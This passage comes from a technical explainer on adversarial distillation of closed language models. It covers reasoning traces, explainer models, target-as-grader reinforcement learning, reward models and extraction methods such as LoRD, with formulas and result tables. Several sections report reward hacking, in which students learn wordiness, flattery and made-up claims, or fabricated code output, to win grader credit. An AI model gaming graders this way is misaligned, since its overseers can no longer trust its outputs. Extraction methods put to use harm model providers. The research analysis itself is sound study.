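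| Reconstructed trace | A model under the attacker's control | The question, the answer and any summary |
| After-the-fact explanation | Any capable model | The question and a finished answer |

A true trace contains the calculations and false starts as the target wrote them. A summary leaves much of this out, and in *The Distillation Game* students learned less from summaries than from full traces, though generally more than from answers alone. The web-agent experiments suggest the same. The researchers' student had a success rate of 24.4% when they collected data from Gemini 3 Pro with a high thinking budget, and 41.5% with a lower one. They suspect that with the high budget the model did more of its reasoning in hidden text and condensed what it wrote in the visible text, but they did not test that explanation separately.

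A reconstructed trace is an attempt to approximate the target model's hidden reasoning, as in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). Such a trace may be useful even if it is inaccurate. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) cautions that an improvement in the student model does not prove anyone recovered the original reasoning.

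An after-the-fact explanation only has to connect a question to an answer that is already known. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini questions with their reference answers and had it write a short explanation of the steps between them. This method uses no hidden trace, and the explanation need not resemble how anyone first reached the answer.

A student can still learn from such text, because the loss depends only on the words in the example. If each step follows from the question and the steps before it, the student can learn to produce that kind of step, however the text was produced. Mathematics students similarly learn from textbook proofs, although a published proof rarely shows how its author found the result. The risk is that a step makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer. An explanation of 47 × 36 that begins "try 1,692" reaches the right result, but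 a student facing a new multiplication cannot know which number to try.

### A small model that explains known solutions

The Japanese company Sakana AI designed a training method to address that problem. Cetin and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the question and the correct solution, and used RL to train it to write explanations that another model could learn from. Because the solution is in the prompt and every explanation gets a score, the Qwen model can learn even from problems it can't solve.

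To calculate the score, they showed the explanation to a second 7B model acting as the student:

reward = S − λK

S measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution when given the question and the explanation. K measures how much the explainer's probabilities for each token of the explanation differ from those of the student, which is given the question but not the solution. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Each term combines an average over tokens with the single worst token, so one unexplained leap still affects the term noticeably in a long text.

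An explanation that simply gives the answer, 1,692, would make S high, because the student could copy the number. It would also make K high, because a student with only the question would be unlikely to write that number first. Splitting 36 into 30 and 6 adds little to K, because the student might well have taken that step itself.

After training the explainer, the researchers had it explain about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems and fine-tuned new students on the unedited results. For comparison, they used traces that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had written for the same problems and that another company, Bespoke Labs, had cleaned up. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

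| Student | Examples | Before training | R1's traces | 7B model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The explanations did better in every row, even for students more than four times the size of the model that wrote them. The advantage was largest with 1,000 examples. With 17,000 examples and the larger student, it was under two points, and the difference on AIME was one problem out of 30. DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on 800,000 examples, averages 76.3 on these tests, so the small explainer did not beat R1's traces at full scale. The explainer also depended partly on R1, because the researchers first fine-tuned it briefly on the Bespoke Labs dataset to teach it the format.

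A further experiment supports the reward itself. Before any RL, the researchers had the model write 16 explanations of every problem, ranked them by the reward, and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. Higher-ranked explanations produced better students, with a correlation above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked set alone achieved 90% of the gain from training on R1's traces. A small model could evidently already write good explanations, and much of the difficulty was in identifying them.

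An attacker mainly needs a supply of correct solutions, which might come from textbooks, public datasets or the target's visible answers. According to Hugging Face, the software company Cursor uses a related idea on its own model, Composer 2.5. The model with a hint in its prompt acts as the teacher for the same model without the hint. In both cases the teacher has more information than the student but is no larger.

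### Why providers hide the trace

Results from early 2025 show how much a competitor can gain from visible reasoning traces. A 32B model trained to imitate R1's traces improved more than a similar model did from 10,000 steps of RL, and Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from the s1 data, which anyone could collect through Google's API. Guha and colleagues say that the release of models with visible traces, including Gemini, QwQ and R1, made it possible to train small models on long reasoning. Google's API now returns summaries instead of full traces, so a researcher could no longer collect the s1 data in the same way from a current Gemini model.

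The Frontier Model Forum calls traces "a prime target" for adversarial distillation because they reflect how a model reaches an answer, and says that companies typically obscure them. Its members have an obvious interest in obscuring traces, but the experiments support the claim that traces are valuable for distillation. Google and Anthropic have since reported campaigns that tried to collect their models' reasoning.

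Providers may also hide traces for safety, because a model can write something harmful in its trace that it leaves out of its answer. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, once with the trace included and once with it hidden. Without the company's external safety filter, R1 scored 35.0 with the trace included and 58.0 with it hidden, where higher means safer. With the filter, the scores were 89.3 and 96.3. DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on this benchmark to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. On the other five safety benchmarks, hiding the trace changed the score by about a point at most. Hiding traces may therefore prevent some harmful output, but these tests support the practice less strongly than the distillation results do.

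### What students lose or pick up

Small students lose much of the ability that the traces demonstrate. DeepSeek's 1.5B student scores about 10 points lower than its 32B student on MATH-500 and 44 points lower on AIME. Longer problems leave more room for error. A student that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes about 90% of 100-step solutions without a mistake, but at 99% per step it completes 37%. The student can fix some mistakes by checking its work, but only if it can recognise them. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

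More detail in the trace doesn't necessarily help. *MI-Distillation* (2026) describes a conflict between how much information a trace contains and how easily a small student can learn from it. A trace that skips to the conclusion leaves out the reasoning, while a very detailed one may be in a form the student struggles to reproduce. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by building traces around the student's own attempts. On questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, these traces worked better than the original traces or answers alone for all four students tested.

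Benchmarks can also make distillation look more complete than it is. Mathematics and code account for three-quarters of the examples used to train DeepSeek's students, and for most of the headline results. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 saved several times the pre-training compute otherwise needed for a given GPQA score, but orders of magnitude more than that for MATH, and warns against inferring a general saving from either. Guha and colleagues held some tests back until their recipe was final. Their 7B student scored 53.3 on one of these, AIME 2025, up from 8.0 before training. Its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 on another, the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which require specialised knowledge in many fields that practice in solving problems had not supplied.

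Traces can also contain errors. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning, and the student still improved. Guha and colleagues likewise found that filtering out wrong answers brought no clear benefit.

Unnecessary reasoning may be the more persistent problem. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 overthinks simple questions, and *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that student models can inherit this habit. Cetin and colleagues found traces in which R1 proposed checking a result on a calculator or drifted into jokes, and the training loss gives each token in these passages the same weight as a token in a calculation.

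Shortening the traces helps only if the right parts are removed. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), researchers kept 200 steps from each trace. Much of the middle was redundant, and students trained on steps from both the beginning and the end scored higher on average than students trained on whole traces. Keeping only the beginning or only the end worked less well. But shortening the web agent's reasoning to a fixed number of characters cut thoughts off halfway, which the researchers suspect can be worse than having no reasoning at all. In agentic records, length may even be a good sign. Raoof and colleagues got their best results by discarding records with fewer than five turns, and the advantage remained when they trained on the same number of tokens. Each extra turn usually contains a new command and its result, while extra mathematical reasoning may only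 repeat what the model has already worked out.

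## Third tier: using the target model as a grader

In the third tier, the student writes the attempts and the target model only judges them. This addresses a weakness of imitation. During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text that the target wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which may already contain a slip unlike anything in the training examples, and one slip makes the next more likely. In a lecture on synthetic data, Lambert compares this, only as an analogy, with a result about machines that learn by copying an expert. If the learner errs at a rate ε per step while following the expert's path, its total error over L steps on its own can grow with εL². If it practises on its own path and gets corrections there, the total grows only with εL. For ε = 0.001 and L = 1,000, ignoring constants, the totals are 1,000 errors, or one at every step, and one error overall.

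An attacker can have the target score rollouts during RL, so every update requires new queries. Alternatively, the attacker can collect scores or comparisons once, train a reward model to predict them, and run RL against the reward model.

### Scoring rollouts while training runs

A request for a mark out of ten leaves the grader to decide what matters, whereas a rubric settles that in advance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual arithmetic. For each criterion k, which has a weight wₖ, the grader returns gₖ = 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

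R = Σₖ wₖgₖ / Σₖ wₖ

A criterion can also describe a fault, in which case the response earns the weight by avoiding it.

Suppose the question is how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 2 points for cooling it under running water, 2 for explaining when to see a doctor and 1 for warning against ice. The student makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
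| A | Ice | 0.2 | −1.00 |
| B | Running water | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| C | Doctor | 0.4 | −0.33 |
| D | All three | 1.0 | 1.67 |

The last column comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so D's advantage is (1.0 − 0.5)/0.3 = 1.67. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in D and lowers the probability of those in the other three attempts, weighting A three times as heavily as B or C. Most versions limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and some add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

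Only differences between scores within the group affect training. A grader that halved every score would leave the advantages unchanged, but if it gave all four attempts 0.4, the student would learn nothing from them. The grader therefore has to distinguish between attempts by the same model, which are often similar.

*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token in an attempt. If D opens with a pointless sentence, training reinforces that sentence too. B and C get the same advantage even though each contains something the other lacks, because the total score doesn't show which criteria they met.

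### Training a reward model on collected judgements

A reward model needs a set of judgements to learn from, and these are often comparisons: the target sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a single number r. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that the preferred response wins is σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training minimises

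L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the preferred response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected response scores 1 higher, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores about equally.

Companies also use their own models as graders. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model compares two responses against written principles, and the comparisons train a preference model that guides RL. Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for learning from preferences.

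Once trained, a reward model can score any number of rollouts on the attacker's own hardware. Its weakness is that its training set covers only certain kinds of responses, and RL keeps changing what the student writes.

### Judgements that need token probabilities

A developer who runs both models can get a much more detailed signal than a score. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the target computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's rollout at that point. The advantage of token yₜ is

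Aₜ = log p_target(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.5. The advantage is 0.59 if the target gives it 0.9, and −2.30 if the target gives it 0.05. Each token in the rollout gets its own correction. Averaged over many rollouts, this penalises the student for writing things the target would rarely write, but hardly penalises it for leaving out some of the things the target might write. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the company Thinking Machines Lab that this method matched an RL-trained model in 7–10 times fewer training steps.

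An outsider usually can't do this with a closed model. The API would have to return the target's probability for every token of a text the student wrote, but the top-20 lists that some APIs return cover only the tokens the target generates.

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a much less demanding version. They showed a grader the problem and the student's whole solution, asked whether it was correct, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. The basic reward is

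p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

and they set it to zero below a threshold, which was 0.35 in the grade-school experiments. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.67, which tells the student more than a plain "yes" would.

Their grader for grade-school problems was Qwen3-8B, an open model, and their main student was Galactica-125M, a very small model that wrote its solutions as Python programs. The student scored 21.8% on GSM8K after a short round of fine-tuning. RL with different sources of reward then gave these results:

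| Source of the reward | Problems available | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the dataset | 7,356 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B's "yes" probability | the same 7,356 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B's "yes" probability | 385,000 | 33.1 |
| Match with Qwen3-8B's answers, given without reasoning | 384,000 | 28.9 |
| Match with GPT-4's answers, given with reasoning | 385,000 | 36.0 |

On the same problems, the grader was nearly as useful as the correct answers, and it could also score problems that had no known answer. Qwen3-8B was more useful as a grader than as a source of quick answers, about half of which differed from the dataset's answers. But GPT-4's worked answers were more useful than Qwen3-8B's grades. Shen and colleagues conclude that online grading is superior to fixed answers, but the results in this table support that only when they add a second reward from a model already trained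 to rank GSM8K solutions. That combination reached 40.7%.

The method also worked on harder problems. With Qwen3.5-9B as the grader and without access to any correct answers, a student with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 9.2% to 15.5% on AIME 2024. An attacker could in principle apply the method to a closed model that still returns its most likely tokens, since these would normally include both "yes" and "no". However, OpenAI's reasoning models no longer return their most likely tokens.

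### Judgements inferred from the target's answers

Several methods need only the target's text, and some never ask the target for a grade. In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided direct grading because they consider it biased and inconsistent. They had the target answer each question many times and treated an answer as correct if more than 70% of the responses agreed on it. They then fine-tuned a student on the target's responses, sampled 30 attempts per question from the student, and labelled each attempt by whether it matched the target's answer.

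These labels trained a reward model to rank correct responses from the target above correct ones from the student, and both above the student's wrong ones. RL against that reward model improved every student they tried:

| Target | Student | Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | With reward model and RL | Target's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1B | GSM8K | 61.0 | 64.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1B | MMLU-Pro | 31.0 | 35.3 | 56.9 |
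| Llama 3 8B | 3B | GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3B | MMLU-Pro | 31.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 |

MMLU-Pro is a set of professional-level questions from many fields. The 3B student slightly outscored its 8B target on both benchmarks. This is possible because RL rewards the student's best attempts instead of training it to match the target's average response.

The reward model's contribution is less clear. In the experiments with the 8B target and the 3B student on GSM8K, it scored 0.68 at telling the student's correct responses from its wrong ones, but 0.94 at telling the target's correct responses from the student's correct ones. It was better at identifying which model wrote a response than at judging whether the response was correct. Zhang and colleagues also set any positive reward to zero when the student's final answer didn't match the target's, so part of the signal came from comparing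 answers.

Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) uses the target's answer to choose between two of the student's own attempts. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a method designed specifically for extraction. The student samples two responses to a prompt, then takes one training step toward the target's response. LoRD checks which sample's probability rose by the larger proportion. For example, if one goes from 0.010 to 0.014 and the other from 0.012 to 0.013, LoRD takes the first, which rose by 40%, to be closer to the target's response. It prefers that sample and trains the student to widen the gap in probability between the two. A second term keeps the target's own response more probable than the rejected sample. If neither attempt is good enough, the target's response replaces the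 preferred sample.

Liang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the target and Llama3-8B as the student, with remarkably few queries:

| Task (measure) | Queries | Student before | Fine-tuning | LoRD | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 0.105 | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.313 |
| Finnish to English (BLEU-4) | 16 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| PIQA, everyday physics (accuracy) | 64 | 0.622 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.828 |

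BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRD added a little more. On summarisation, Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods. Sixteen examples can't contain much about Czech, so the student must already have known how to translate and probably learned mainly how to present the result.

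*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* is a larger test with a more recent target. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft Research, collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a discriminator, a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score, to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the student's. The student wrote eight answers per prompt and trained with GRPO to get higher scores from the discriminator, while the discriminator kept training on the student's latest answers.

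GPT-4o then graded the students' responses to new prompts from the same collection:

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning on the answers | Discriminator as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Fine-tuned students shared more exact phrases with GPT-5-Chat but scored lower. Human raters also preferred the discriminator-trained students in most comparisons.

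However, these students' responses averaged 414–439 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and about 320 for the fine-tuned students. GPT-4o's instructions included level of detail as a criterion, so some of the gain may be a reward for length. A 14B model that matches GPT-5-Chat on this test earns similar ratings from the grader in ordinary chat, which is a much narrower achievement than matching GPT-5-Chat's abilities.

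This kind of comparison can also produce a rubric. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model compares several of the target's answers with the student's current rollouts and writes criteria that capture what the rollouts lack. Each rollout is then scored against those criteria.

The methods differ in what the target has to return:

| Method | What the target supplies | Target's token probabilities |
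|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | A probability for every token in each rollout | Needed |
| Shen and colleagues | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Needed for two tokens |
| Rubric scoring | A written verdict on each criterion | Not needed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Many answers per question | Not needed |
| LoRD | An answer to each prompt | Not needed |
| Ye and colleagues | An answer to each prompt | Not needed |

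In the last three rows, the target only answers questions, as in the first tier. The attacker produces the judgements later, on its own machines.

### When a strong grader matters

A grader adds little where a program can check the answer, and a learned grader can do harm. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared answer checkers during RL on mathematics problems, using GPT-4o as an independent reference. After about 450 training iterations, a small model fine-tuned to verify answers was giving much higher rewards than GPT-4o's verdicts justified. The rule-based checker's rewards stayed consistent with GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

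Open-ended work is different. No program can decide whether a medical explanation is complete or a research report answers its question, and in a long response the grader has to find the relevant passage before it can judge it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader matters here. They had several models apply rubrics to the same responses and compared each verdict with the majority view of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6:

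| Grader | Agreement, medical (%) | Agreement, science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (open) | 61.9 | 67.5 |

They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter student with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the grader. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, the student was still improving when training ended at 0.316. Rezaei and colleagues made the same change of grader on science questions, and the student's best score rose by about three points.

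So grader quality matters, but some of the best graders are open. Once a rubric exists, gpt-oss-120b applies it almost as reliably as GPT-5, and anyone can run it without permission. This bears on the dispute over how much DeepSeek's reported grading queries helped it. A closed model may still be better at writing the rubric or at judging work much longer than these responses, but this comparison didn't test either possibility.

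### How grading goes wrong

Graders make mistakes, and Lambert cites research showing that language models are inconsistent evaluators. In the burn example, if the grader wrongly gives B a score of 1.0, the mean rises to 0.65. B's advantage goes from −0.33 to 0.98 and D's falls from 1.67 to 0.98, so training reinforces B's incomplete answer as strongly as D's complete one.

Small graders often make errors like this. Shen and colleagues gave them 200 pairs of solutions, each with one right and one wrong. With a fixed rubric and a score out of ten, Qwen3-8B rated the correct solution higher in 74.5% of the grade-school pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in 57.5%. Using the probability of "yes" as the score raised these figures to 88% and 82%, perhaps partly because whole-number scores often tie.

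Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of rollouts, but biases do not, because RL reinforces whatever the grader consistently overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the habits students acquire. Lambert adds that models favour their own writing. Using the target to grade a student's rollouts may therefore pull the student towards the target's style, even though the student never trains on the target's text.

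Length is the best-documented case. Rezaei and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 7B student on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had a language model extract and check the factual claims in its responses. With training, the number of claims per response rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that were false or made up rose from 30.5% to 45.1%, which means such claims went from about 5 per response to 17. An automated audit will make some errors, but the increase is large. A rubric that awards points for what a response mentions rewards the student for mentioning more and doesn't penalize invented details.

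Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much their students were learning to satisfy only the grader. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria for which the student had newly gained credit and calculated the share that all three models on the reference panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Larger students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader in the same way.

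The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit when the response met only part of a criterion. For example, if a rubric required cooling a burn under running water for at least ten minutes, the grader might give full credit for just "cool the burn". In 35%, it credited something that the response had implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same.

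A better grader doesn't help with a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to judge the responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the one trained with gpt-oss-120b. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Learned reward models can also suffer from overoptimisation, where the student starts producing responses whose scores no longer track their quality, and keeps earning high rewards for them. Ye and colleagues showed this by freezing their discriminator before RL began. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like GPT-5-Chat's. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

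That remedy requires no new queries to the target in their method, because the discriminator compares new rollouts with answers they had already collected. To keep a reward model built from the target's preferences current, someone has to query the target about the new rollouts.

Direct grading can fail just as badly. In some of Shen and colleagues' runs without correct answers, the student stopped writing code and still got high rewards from Qwen3-8B. The researchers tried giving zero reward to any program shorter than four lines, but this sometimes left the student with no reward. Mixing in problems with known answers was more reliable and produced their best AIME results.

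### Cost and delay

Grading during training takes a large number of queries. Rezaei and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and went through the data five times, so each prompt needed 80 grading calls. The total was about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts, even though each call covered the whole rubric. Grading each criterion in a separate call would have multiplied those totals by the number of criteria in the rubric.

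Lambert estimates that feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent per prompt, compared with $1–10 or more for a person's judgement. At those rates, a million grades would cost less than $10,000 from the model and at least $1 million from people. Long rollouts cost more to grade, because the provider charges for every token the grader reads, and the record of an agent's work can be far longer than a medical answer.

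Delay may be the greater obstacle. GRPO can't calculate an advantage until it has scores for the whole group, so slow responses, rate limits and failed calls all hold up the next update, as Rezaei and colleagues warn. Each of their updates had to wait for 2,048 grades if it used 128 prompts, as the batch size suggests. Grading time also depends on the form of the grade. On their own hardware, Shen and colleagues needed 49 seconds to grade 200 pairs of solutions by the "yes" probability, 152 seconds with a rubric and 360 seconds when the grader compared each solution with a reference.

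A local reward model avoids waiting for the target model's responses during training. Ye and colleagues collected 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat in advance, then trained their 14B student in about 30 hours on 16 GPUs without further queries.

Rezaei and colleagues removed the grader altogether. Qwen2.5 7B met 33% of the medical criteria when given only the question and 78% when the rubric was also in its prompt, so they used the model with the rubric as a teacher for the same model without it, much as Cursor did with hints. Averaged over four students, this improved medical scores by 6.1 points and science scores by 4.9, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The Qwen2.5 students' responses were also much shorter. An attacker who had the target write one rubric for each medical prompt would need 12,519 queries instead of a million, and would never send the target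 the student's responses.

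## Why copied data is usually followed by reinforcement learning

A grader, whether a model or a program, is useful only when some of the student's attempts are better than others. When every attempt at a question fails, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Initial fine-tuning on examples solves this cold-start problem, and a stronger model's answers or traces are a convenient source of those examples.

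### From no successes to a few

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and the student solves each question with probability p. A group of G attempts can teach it something only if the group contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. With those settings, the success rate has a large effect:

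| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | Useful questions out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 56% | 18 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 32 |

At a 5% success rate, most of the mixed groups contain a single success. That success gets an advantage of 3.87 and the 15 failures get −0.26 each, so training pushes hard towards the one attempt that worked. The successes have to be spread across questions, because a student that always solves one question in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5% but produces no mixed groups.

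Some developers discard groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and keep sampling until the batch is full, as ByteDance and Tsinghua University did in *DAPO* (2025). At a success rate of 0.1%, they would have to try about 63 questions to find each useful one, and at a success rate of zero the batch would never fill.

*How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (Lin and Ie, 2026) calculates how much time imitation saves. In its simplified model of training, the success rate p rises at a speed proportional to p² with RL, and to p with likelihood training, which maximises the log-probability of the correct answer. Starting from a small p₀, RL therefore needs time proportional to 1/p₀, while likelihood training needs time proportional to only log(1/p₀). If every constant is 1, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes 998 units of time with RL and 6.2 with likelihood training.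 Starting from 5%, RL takes 18 units and likelihood training takes 2.3.

Likelihood training learns mistakes just as quickly. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in a set of finance questions, likelihood training lost 6–7 points, while a method partway towards RL lost less than one. This gives a reason for the usual order, in which imitation gets the student started and RL then stops it from fitting the errors in the examples.

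Experiments on unusual tasks show the same problem. *Wan-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a video model to solve mazes before applying RL. RL alone had given poor results because the base model almost never produced an exactly correct solution. The cold start can be small. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) trained a model for operations research, using 1,410 checked demonstrations and only 25 training updates before RL. Of those demonstrations, 405 came from problems on which the base model had scored zero.

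### The same questions, three ways of training

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation, RL and the two in sequence, as part of a study of protections against extraction. The study used eight base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and gave each model the same questions for distillation as for RL. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL, except for the smallest student, which learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The teacher wrote one solution per question, and the students trained on each solution once.

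The scores are averages over GSM8K and two sets of harder problems, Minerva Math and MATH-500:

| Base model | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | not run |
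| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | not run |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

RL beat distillation for seven of the eight models, usually by 1–5 points. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, tended to write Python code and then make up its output. RL reinforced this because it often gave the right answer, while distillation removed it because the teacher's solutions contained no code.

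Distilling before RL did best in all five cases where Javaheri and colleagues tried it, but they had too little computing power to test it on models above 3 billion parameters. Compared with RL alone, distilling first added only 0.5–1.3 points for the Qwen models, and 0.3 in a separate run with the 0.5B model. It added 6.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 6.8 for Gemma 2B, which had scored far lower at the start. This pattern fits the cold-start explanation, although the model families also differ in what they learned in pre-training.

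### What a model can sometimes solve, and how often

Pass@k results help explain why the combination works. Javaheri and colleagues also sampled 256 solutions to each question from three of the base models and their trained versions, and calculated pass@k for k up to 128. RL raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more at high k. In other words, distillation widened the range of problems the student could sometimes solve, and RL made it succeed more often. Doing both gave the highest pass@1 and sometimes a higher pass@k.

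On a test of ten problems, a distilled student that solves each one 10% of the time would have a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@64 of 99.9%. An RL-trained student that always solves four of the problems and never solves the other six would score 40% on both measures. The RL-trained student is more accurate, but the distilled one is the better starting point for further RL because it occasionally solves each problem.

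Javaheri and colleagues trace the difference to the two training objectives. The imitation loss is high when the student assigns low probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student spreads its probability over every kind of solution it sees, and some of that probability goes to wrong answers. RL rewards correct solutions without penalising the student for leaving some out, so the student tends to concentrate on the ones that already work.

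*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar contrast for a 7B Qwen mathematics model. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces raised pass@k well above the base model's, while RL remained limited by what the base model could already solve. However, *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports that when a 1.5B model was trained on traces chosen to demonstrate reasoning without adding any knowledge, its accuracy improved but the range of problems it could solve did not. The paper concludes that distillation widens that range only when it brings in new knowledge. If so, an attacker gains more from a target that knows things the student doesn't than from one that only reasons more methodically.

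### Why DeepSeek found the opposite

These results seem to contradict DeepSeek's 2025 comparison, in which Qwen2.5-32B gained more from imitating R1 than from a long run of RL. The distilled model scored 72.6 to the RL-trained model's 47.0 on AIME 2024, and 57.2 to 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

A weak RL procedure explains at most part of the gap. *DAPO* reports a score of 30 on AIME from training the same base model with plain GRPO. Changes such as discarding groups of answers that were all right or all wrong raised the score to 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek used. That is still almost 23 points below the distilled model.

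The choice of test matters more. Javaheri and colleagues evaluated both the *DAPO* model and DeepSeek's distilled one on their own benchmarks, and the order reversed:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | Average on Javaheri's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| RL (*DAPO*) | 50 | 93.6 |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6 | 91.4 |

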